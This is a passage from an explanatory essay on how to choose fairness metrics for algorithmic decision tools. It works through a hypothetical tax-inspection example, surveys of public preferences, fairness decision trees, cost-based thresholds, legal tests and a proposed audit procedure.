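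Participants may have favoured statistical parity because it was the easiest metric to check, requiring only a count of the flags in each group. Srivastava and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 20 people per scenario and showed them all four metrics already calculated. Statistical parity still fitted the responses of 17 of the 20 in the crime scenario, but only 9 of the 20 in the cancer scenario. The researchers describe both results as majorities, but 9 of 20 is less than half.

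The results also depend on which metrics participants are offered. The four metrics did not include equal false positive rates, the measure ProPublica had relied on. When the researchers added it and other metrics and removed statistical parity, no metric clearly fitted most participants. In a 2020 experiment, Galen Harrison and colleagues asked 502 people to compare pairs of imperfect models for bail decisions. More of them preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but each side of every trade-off had strong support from a substantial share of participants.

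People's answers also change with the stakes. Srivastava and colleagues offered people three algorithms. The first was correct for 99% of men and 89% of women, the second for 92% and 90%, and the third for 86% of both. More people chose the first when a mistake could lead to a patient's death or a longer prison sentence than when it concerned flu symptoms or the amount of bail. Choosing the third is levelling down, because it is worse for women than either of the others.

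Luo and colleagues found almost the opposite about statistical parity. They met people without AI expertise one at a time, introduced them to eight metrics, and asked how they would check a credit-scoring program for fairness. Participants decided which traits to protect, which metric to use for each trait, and how large a deviation to allow. They could also invent a metric. The 26 who focused on the program's results made 128 choices.

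| Metric | What it requires | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Changing only this trait would not change a person's result | 31 |
| Participant's own metric | Usually a combination of the others | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | Creditworthy people are approved equally often in each group | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | Equal approval rates among people alike in, for example, the size of the loan | 18 |
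| Consistency | Similar people get similar results | 18 |
| Equalized odds | Equal true and false positive rates | 10 |
| Statistical parity | Equal approval rates | 0 |

That leaves only three choices for the two remaining options, one of which was predictive parity, Northpointe's main defence.

The two studies differ too much to show which one measured what the public thinks. Srivastava and colleagues inferred a metric from quick judgements about race and sex, while participants in the credit study spent a whole session building a test and explaining their reasons. The word "discriminatory" may also have drawn attention to differences between groups, whereas a loan applicant may naturally think about individual treatment. Ferrara notes that the way people gather and express requirements affects which metric they end up with.

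In the credit study, 20 of the 26 participants used different metrics for different traits in the same program, and those who wanted to protect gender chose seven different metrics between them. Many worried about traits that no discrimination law covers. Fifteen wanted to check whether the program treated people with and without a telephone differently. Participants also allowed only small gaps. Those who wanted equalized odds for foreign workers, for example, accepted an average deviation of 3.2%, while researchers often accept gaps of 10 percentage points.

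People may also dislike the remedy for a disparity they can see. One of Holstein and colleagues' interviewees worked on a search engine that returned mostly white men for "CEO". When the team tested ways to change this, many users objected that the company was manipulating the results.

### Welfare recipients and everyone else

Participants in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment had nothing to gain or lose from the algorithms they judged. To find out how much a personal stake matters, Mengchen Dong of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Jean-François Bonnefon of the Toulouse School of Economics and their colleagues asked more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK about welfare decisions. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) summarizes their three surveys.

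Participants chose between waiting longer, such as eight weeks, for a human administrator's decision and getting a faster decision from an AI with a 5 to 30% higher risk of wrongful rejection. Many were willing to accept slightly less accuracy for a shorter wait, but people who received benefits were significantly more reluctant to accept the AI than people who did not.

The researchers also asked each group to predict the other's answers. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust the AI, even in the British survey, where accurate predictions earned a bonus. Recipients understood the other group better. Telling participants that they could appeal to a human administrator increased trust only slightly.

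A representative survey can hide this disagreement, because recipients made up only about 20% of the American sample. Suppose 60% of non-recipients and 30% of recipients would accept a particular system. Overall support would then be 54%, even though most of the people whose benefits were at risk opposed it.

These surveys covered speed and wrongful rejections, so they do not show which fairness metric recipients would prefer. They still give reason to doubt fairness-metric surveys limited to the general public, and officials who think they can imagine what recipients want.

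### Can public preference settle the question?

The argument for following the public is that choosing a metric means choosing between values, and engineers have no special authority over values. Srivastava and colleagues argue that because predictions affect people's lives, the most appropriate metric is the one that matches people's own idea of fairness in that setting. The argument is most convincing for public bodies. A tax office inspects people on behalf of all taxpayers, and it is hard to see why a consultant's view of fairness should count for more than the taxpayers' view.

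A majority may prefer a fairness metric because it protects the majority. Suppose nine-tenths of a country's taxpayers belong to group B, and an honest filer has a 10% chance of inspection in B but a 40% chance in A. If the only way to equalize those rates were to inspect more people in B, most voters would have a selfish reason to keep the gap. Their support for it wouldn't establish that it was fair to A. Laws against discrimination exist partly because majorities have often voted for unfair treatment of minorities.

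The Max Planck and Toulouse researchers warn against designing welfare systems solely by the will of the majority, and want vulnerable groups to help develop them. This would make it harder to overlook a minority, but somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give each group's view. Honest filers in A and B both risk needless inspection, while people who depend on public services lose out when the office misses faulty returns. If voters wanted two incompatible metrics, the office would still have to choose between them.

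Public opinion is therefore better evidence about what people will accept, and what worries them, than about which metric is fair. It can show an office that it has overlooked a trait or misjudged how much a mistake hurts. But a survey that asks only which metric an algorithm should satisfy gives people no way to say that they do not want the algorithm at all. In the British welfare survey, many participants preferred a human caseworker even to an AI that was just as fast and accurate, and Amsterdam's Participation Council wanted the city to abandon Smart Check.

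## Ways to choose a metric, and how well they hold up

An office that has consulted the public still has to turn what people told it into a number its engineers can monitor. Researchers have proposed several methods for this, but they lead to different metrics for the tax tool, and one of them would have the office inspect every return in group A.

### Decision trees

*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) presented a free program that calculates many fairness metrics at once. The data scientists and policymakers who tried it before its release complained that it had too many metrics and no guidance on which ones mattered for their problem. The researchers then worked with policymakers to draw a "Fairness Tree", a chart of questions that leads to a metric.

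The user first decides whether they are worried about who gets selected or about who is harmed by mistakes. If mistakes are the concern, they then decide whether the intervention is punitive, such as jail, or assistive, such as a food subsidy. Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, in *Bias and Fairness*, explain that a punitive programme harms people it includes by mistake, so the user should compare false positives. An assistive programme harms people it leaves out by mistake, so false negatives matter more.

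An inspection is a burden, so the tax office takes the punitive branch. It must then decide which people to compare.

| People compared | Calculation | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the group | Wrong flags / all returns | 20% | 8% | Fails |
| People flagged | Wrong flags / all flags | 40% | 40% | Passes |
| Honest filers | Wrong flags / all sound returns | 40% | 10% | Fails |

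The tree narrows dozens of metrics to three, but the choice between the last two rows is the one that divided Northpointe and ProPublica. Rodolfa and colleagues offer the tree as a way to structure a discussion and acknowledge that it can't provide a single right answer.

Their advice is more definite for assistive programmes with few places. Suppose a programme reaches 2% of the people in need in one group and 1% in another. The shares it misses, 98% and 99%, look similar, although people in need in the first group are twice as likely to get help. In such cases they recommend comparing the shares reached.

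Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, drew a longer tree, the "Fairness Compass", for the insurer AXA. Its main questions are:

1. Is there a policy of boosting a disadvantaged group? If so, the user chooses between equal numbers and equal rates, which is statistical parity.
2. If not, do base rates differ, and should the metric accept the difference? If it should not, the answer is again a form of statistical parity.
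3. Are the labels reliable? If they are not, and nobody can correct them, the user should avoid metrics that depend on them.
4. Is fairness more sensitive to *precision* (the share of flags that are right) or to *recall* (the share of faults caught)?
5. Does the tool produce a score or a decision, and which kind of error matters more?

If the tax office has no policy of boosting either group, accepts that the base rates differ and trusts its labels, the fourth question decides the result. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest precision when a flag has punitive consequences, and give fraud checks on insurance claims as an example. That leads to predictive parity, which the tax tool satisfies.

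An office worried about honest filers might prefer to equalize false positive rates. But to reach that metric in the Compass, it would first have to choose recall, which is calculated without honest filers, and then name false positives as the worse error. Few people with that worry would start by choosing recall.

In *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, Buijsman (2023) got two different metrics from the Compass for the same loan program. A bank that wants to improve disadvantaged people's access to credit would naturally answer yes to the first question, which leads to statistical parity. But Liu and colleagues (2018) had shown that statistical parity can lead a bank to make more loans that people can't repay, leaving the disadvantaged group worse off. With other answers, the Compass recommended equal false positive rates, which avoids this harm. Buijsman argues that well-meaning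 users can end up with a metric that defeats their purpose unless they have an independent way to check it.

*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) sets out 13 selection criteria and a diagram that starts from the legal framework. The diagram marks metrics as recommended, inadvisable or ruled out, so more than one may be acceptable. If the tax office trusts its records, cares most about precision and wrong flags, and keeps a fixed cut-off, the recommendation is predictive parity. If it suspects that inspectors have always looked harder at group A, the recommendation becomes statistical parity. This one change in what the office believes about its records would lead it to flag 350 returns in each group instead of leaving the tool alone.

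The AI Verify Foundation, which maintains a testing toolkit launched by Singapore's government, reduced the Aequitas tree to three questions. The last asks whether the final decision depends heavily on the model, and the answer determines whether the metric divides by the model's predictions or by true outcomes. For the tax office, how often inspectors overrule the tool would therefore determine whether the metric measures errors among flagged taxpayers or among honest ones. That seems a weak reason to put one group's complaint ahead of the other's.

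There seems to be no published test of whether different people who use the same tree on the same case reach the same metric. Such a test would be easy to run and would help show whether there is a rule that competent people would apply alike. The indirect evidence is discouraging. *RecSys Fairness Metrics* (2022) criticizes one tree for assuming that users know policy jargon such as "punitive or assistive", and for covering only yes-or-no decisions. Cheng's *What is the Fairness Tree?*, which presents a pilot version of the Fairness Tree from Carnegie Mellon University, tells users who can't answer a question to follow both branches and pick the metric they like better. This is sensible advice, but it makes the choice depend on the user's preference.

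### Stating the moral assumption

Some of the questions in these trees depend on why the user thinks the groups differ. In 2016 Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian named two opposing views. One, "what you see is what you get", is that the records reflect the quality that matters, so differences between groups in the records are real. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups do not differ in that quality, so any difference in the records comes from bias or from circumstances outside people's control.

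On the first view, the tax office can accept flagging 50% of group A and 20% of group B. On the second, it should aim for statistical parity. Neither view suits every case. Ruf and Detyniecki point out that 99% of breast cancers occur in women, so a fair diagnostic tool should not flag men and women at the same rate. They think the second view may suit university admissions, where unequal schooling can explain a gap in exam results.

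The two views combine a question of fact with a question of justice, and the tax office needs to separate these questions. Inspectors can check a random sample of returns to find out whether group A's are faulty more often. If they are, the office still has to ask whether the difference is unjust, as it would be if group A had to use a form that hardly anyone could follow. Statistical parity would be a poor remedy, because the form would still confuse people and the office would inspect more honest filers in group B.

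Hoda Heidari and colleagues made the moral assumption more explicit in 2019 by borrowing economists' models of equality of opportunity. These models divide the causes of a person's result into *circumstances*, which should not affect it, and *effort*, for which the person is responsible. People who make the same effort should have the same prospects. If filing an honest return counts as effort, honest filers must face the same chance of inspection in both groups, and so must dishonest filers. This metric is equalized odds. If the form is so confusing that nobody is responsible for a faulty return, everyone counts as having made the same effort, and the metric becomes statistical parity. Two people can use this model correctly and still disagree about the metric, but they will know that they disagree because of their views on responsibility for faulty returns.

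Buijsman instead starts from Rawls, who held that social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. On this approach, an office should identify the most vulnerable group and choose the metric that has the biggest impact on it. If group A is poorer and needless inspections hurt it most, the office should look at false positive rates. The approach doesn't support levelling down, because inspecting more honest people in B does nothing for A. But the worst-off may be people from no particular group, such as those who depend on services that unpaid taxes would have funded.

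The philosophers Michele Loi and Markus Christen also try to avoid relying on one theory. They score each algorithm on six moral principles and weight the scores by how likely each principle is to be true. Buijsman objects that there is no principled way to set the scores or the weights, and that choosing between abstract principles may be harder than deciding which mistake is worse in a particular case. The objection is convincing, though Buijsman's own method also requires a choice of theory.

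### Putting a cost on each error

The cost rule from the philosophical debate, r > w / (1 + w), can also serve as a method of choice. Here r is the probability that a return is faulty, and w is how many times as bad a needless inspection is as a missed fault. If the first costs c_FP and the second c_FN, then w = c_FP / c_FN, and the office should inspect when

r ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a needless inspection costs 1 and a missed fault costs 3, the office should inspect every return whose probability of having a fault is 0.25 or more.

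Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argued for this approach in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treating people with similar risks alike. Equalizing error rates usually requires a different threshold for each group, which means inspecting some people in one group but not some people in the other who are more likely to have filed a faulty return.

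With calibrated scores, returns flagged by the tax tool have a 60% risk in both groups, while unflagged returns have a 40% risk in A and 10% in B. At a threshold of 25%, the office would therefore inspect everyone in A.

| Rule | Honest filers inspected (A, B) | Faults missed (A, B) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original flags | 200, 80 | 200, 80 | 1,120 |
| Inspect at 25% or more | 500, 80 | 0, 80 | 820 |

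By the office's own estimate of costs, the second rule is better. But an honest filer in A is now certain to face an inspection, while one in B has a 10% chance. The tool singles out the 500 extra people using only two facts, that it did not flag them and that they belong to A. If the scores ignored group, every unflagged return would score 22%, and the office would inspect none of them. The argument for a single threshold is much stronger when the estimates reflect facts about individuals than when they mostly reflect a group average.

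The costs may also matter less than they seem to. Saleiro and colleagues note that public programmes often have a fixed capacity. If the tax office had inspectors for only 700 returns, it would choose the 700 riskiest, which are the ones the tool originally flagged. It would choose the same returns for any pair of costs that put the threshold at 60% or lower.

A more serious objection is that the same mistake harms some people more than others. An inspection may take an hour of a salaried employee's time but close a market trader's stall for a day. If the harm of a needless inspection is 3 for a trader instead of 1, the trader's threshold rises from 25% to 50%. The formula can include such differences, but somebody has to estimate them. Rodolfa and colleagues think that reasonable estimates of the individual and social costs are infeasible in most cases.

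They suggest showing decision-makers a range of models instead. In their example, 75% of the best model's flags are right, but the share of wrong flags is 1.3 times as high in one group as in another. A model with 70% of its flags right would reduce that ratio to 1.1, and one with 64% right would make the shares equal. The Mack Institute's *Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes a tool with a similar purpose, which lets people move risk thresholds and see how competing fairness metrics change.

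Every threshold implies a ratio of costs, so the formula is a useful check even when nobody trusts the estimates of those costs. Amsterdam's welfare team could have used it before the live pilot to see what ratio its threshold implied.

### Starting from the law

Another approach is to use the metric a court would use. An American employer would compare selection rates, because a disparate-impact case begins with them. The tax office would get much less guidance from this approach. An American office could defend the gap by showing that nobody intended it, while a European court might weigh the purpose of the inspections against their burden.

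In *Finding the Fairness in AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, Nikola Konstantinov of ETH Zurich says that the yes-or-no question of whether a model is unfair is "essentially juridical". A metric measures a gap, and somebody with authority has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. But lawmakers have not set a limit for most uses, and a tool that is legal may still be unfair.

Legal tests also work poorly when several companies build one system. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, point out that employers are liable for hiring tools they can't inspect, while vendors often can't see how their tools perform at a particular employer. A program that reads résumés may show no bias by itself but contribute to discrimination when an employer combines it with another company's ranking program.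 The rules often don't make clear which stage an employer should measure. Suppose applicants pass through three stages, each with an impact ratio of 0.85. Every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it, with a ratio of 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.61.

Sharma and Molamohammadi also report that researchers found the audits required by New York City's hiring law on only 5% of employers' websites. Outsiders can't tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools.

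### Letting the people affected choose

*EARN Fairness* (2024) describes a trial in which researchers asked 18 people without AI expertise to choose metrics for a credit-rating program. Participants learned about the metrics and each gave a personal preference, then met in groups to review the options and negotiate a shared choice. The researchers wanted to learn which metrics people preferred and why, and how they would settle their differences.

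A tax office could use the same process with filers from both groups, inspectors and people who rely on public services. Showing them figures from the tool would help, since Rodolfa and colleagues find that people struggle to agree on a definition in the abstract. The office would learn about harms it had overlooked, and filers might find the result easier to accept.

It is less clear whether the result would be stable. Another group from the same population might negotiate a different metric, and a confident speaker could sway a small meeting. The credit trial also involved people such a program might score but no lenders, who would bear the cost of a mistake.

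Giving participants more freedom makes them more likely to ask for something impossible. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) describes a prototype that lets people choose from eight metrics, combine as many as they like, or write their own rules about results or procedures. They can set a tolerance between 0 and 100% for each metric. This captures what people want better than a fixed menu. But if filers asked the tax office for equal error rates and equally reliable flags, with no tolerance, someone would need to explain why no imperfect tool could meet both demands unless it never flagged an honest return.

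### Questioning the decision itself

All these methods assume the office will use the tool and only needs to choose a metric. Ben Green's "substantive" approach starts instead from the inequality the tool would act on. Green proposes *relational* reforms, which change the social conditions that make one group look riskier, and *structural* reforms, which change the decision so that a bad score does less harm.

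For the tax office, making its form clearer would be a relational reform. If this reduced group A's share of faulty returns from 50% to 20%, the base rates would match and the metrics would no longer have to conflict. A structural reform might replace most inspections with a letter asking for a missing receipt. The office would still have to decide who gets a letter, but an honest filer who was wrongly flagged would lose only a few minutes.

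In a talk on prediction-based decisions, the statistician Shira Mitchell (2019) observes that designers usually assume a choice between two actions, such as detaining a defendant or not. This leaves out less harmful actions, such as providing transport to court. An engineer may lack the authority to add an option, but the head of a tax office, for example, can redesign a form.

In *Beyond Debiasing*, Balayn and Gürses criticize debiasing as a policy, arguing that EU policymakers treated discrimination as a flaw in datasets that companies could repair. In their view, this lets the companies that build a system decide what counts as discrimination and when they have done enough about it. They also argue that it draws attention away from whether a system's task is desirable and from the growing power of large technology companies. They would limit debiasing to the narrow uses it suits, and give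 the people affected ways to contest a system, trigger an audit or seek a ban. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-society groups, commissioned the report but has not adopted it as its own position.

The pymetrics audit gives some support to the concern about company discretion, since the company had chosen the four-fifths rule and the auditors agreed not to question it. But measuring gaps has also helped critics. ProPublica used error rates to challenge COMPAS, and Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients' health to expose a faulty label. Balayn and Gürses's argument is strongest against a regulator who accepts a good score as proof that a system should exist.

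Some governments have chosen not to use a technology at all. In 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to ban the city's departments from using facial recognition. According to Rodolfa and colleagues, the officials concluded that possible bias and the loss of privacy outweighed any benefit.

The usual reply is that rejecting an algorithm leaves people with a human process that may be worse. Saleiro and colleagues audited models for three kinds of public programme and concluded that the existing alternatives were mostly much more biased. In one project, a US city wanted to offer help to 150 people at high risk of returning to jail. The model was right about 73% of the people it selected, compared with 43% for the city's existing rule.

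Their figures for an HIV clinic are more mixed. They compared two ways of predicting which patients would drop out of care: a model and a set of rules meant to imitate a clinician. Each percentage is the share of a method's unflagged patients who later dropped out.

| Patients | Imitation of a clinician | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| Women | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| White | 10.7% | 8.6% |
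| Black | 7.7% | 7.2% |

The model missed a smaller share in every group. It narrowed the racial gap from 3.0 points to 1.4, but men were still about 1.6 times as likely as women to be missed. The researchers were auditing their own models, and in this case did not compare the model with real clinicians. Their results show why an office should measure its existing process, but not that an algorithm will usually be fairer.

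The reply also leaves out a third option, which is to change the old process without adopting the tool. An office can simplify the form, add random checks or train its inspectors, and compare the results with the tool's.

### A procedure that combines them

People who disagree about fairness could still agree on much of how an office should proceed. The steps below draw on all these approaches and include examples of what a tax office might write.

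| Step | Tax office's entry | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the harm | Honest people lose time and money to needless inspections. We have considered whether a clearer form would make the tool unnecessary. | Judgement, after asking those affected |
| 2. Check the label | We inspected random unflagged returns in each group. | Evidence |
| 3. Fix the legal limits | Our lawyers advised on whether we may use group membership in training or scoring. | Legal interpretation |
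| 4. Choose a primary metric and give reasons | We compare false positive rates, because the harm we named falls on honest filers. | Judgement |
| 5. Report the other metrics | We publish all four cells of the confusion matrix for each group. | Evidence |
| 6. Compare with the existing process | We publish the same counts for inspectors working without the tool. | Evidence |
| 7. Test in use | We score new returns before acting on any scores, then run a small pilot. | Evidence |
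| 8. Set a condition for stopping | We end the pilot if the gap exceeds a limit we set in advance. | Judgement for the limit, evidence for whether the tool exceeds it |

Nobody seems to have tested whether offices that follow a procedure like this make fairer decisions. The case for it is that its steps would have caught past failures, such as the health algorithm's use of cost as a label. Two offices could follow every step and still choose different metrics at step 4, but each would have to give a reason, and an outsider could check whether that reason matched the harm named at step 1.

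Checking the label can take surprisingly few inspections. *Machine learning fairness notions* recommends predictive parity for loans partly because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A tax office that inspects only flagged returns likewise doesn't learn whether the rest were correct, but it can find out more by inspecting some of them at random. If it checked 100 unflagged returns in each group, it would typically estimate the false positive rate at between 36% and 44% in A and between 9% and 11% in B. Those 200 inspections would be enough to reveal the fourfold difference, provided the inspectors judged both groups' returns accurately.

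*Fair Enough* (2021) compared 26 metrics for classification tools on seven datasets and found that the metrics fell into seven clusters, so an office reporting other metrics could choose one from each. It is simpler to publish the number of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each group, because readers can then calculate any metric based on the tool's decisions. If the tool produces scores, the office should also show whether they are calibrated.

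Rodolfa and colleagues suggest testing a tool by first making predictions without acting on them, or by running it alongside the existing process. Once officials act on a score, they may lose the chance to learn whether it was right. A person denied bail, for example, can't show that they would have returned to court. Adding some randomness to the selection can help with this and sometimes reduces disparities too. In one of their projects, the gaps by age and race were large among the 150 people with the highest scores but much smaller among the top 1,000. They suggested choosing 150 at random from the 1,000, which would have made the selection only slightly less accurate.

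The office should write down its stopping condition before the test begins. In Amsterdam, the alderman and some of the engineers saw the same pilot results and disagreed about whether to continue. A limit agreed in advance would have given them a rule to apply, though they might still have argued about whether it was right.

The limit also has to suit the amount of data. Ferrara proposes calculating the smallest disparity an audit could detect in a group of a given size. If the tax office has 500 honest filers in A and 800 in B, and inspects about 40% of each, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 5 points, so a promise to stop at 2 points would mean little with one year's data.

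### Standards that ask for a record

Current standards call for parts of this record. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023, recommends that organizations evaluate fairness and bias, document the results, and have a way to deactivate a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use. IEEE 7003, a 2024 standard from a professional association of engineers, calls for developers to keep a "bias profile", a running record of how they dealt with bias and whom the system might affect. Neither document prescribes a single metric or a maximum gap for every system.

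Ruf and Detyniecki designed the Compass partly to let teams show customers why they chose one metric over another. In the online version, a team can mark its path through the tree and attach a reason to each answer. The tree may not lead every team to the same metric, but these records would show where two teams' answers differed.

A record should state the metric's formula as well as its name, because even official guides get the names wrong. The AI Verify Foundation's guide swaps two definitions, describing the false positive rate as the share of *actual positives* that a model gets wrong. A tax office that followed it would divide missed faults by all faulty returns, get 40% for both group A and group B, and record that honest filers in the two groups faced the same risk of inspection.
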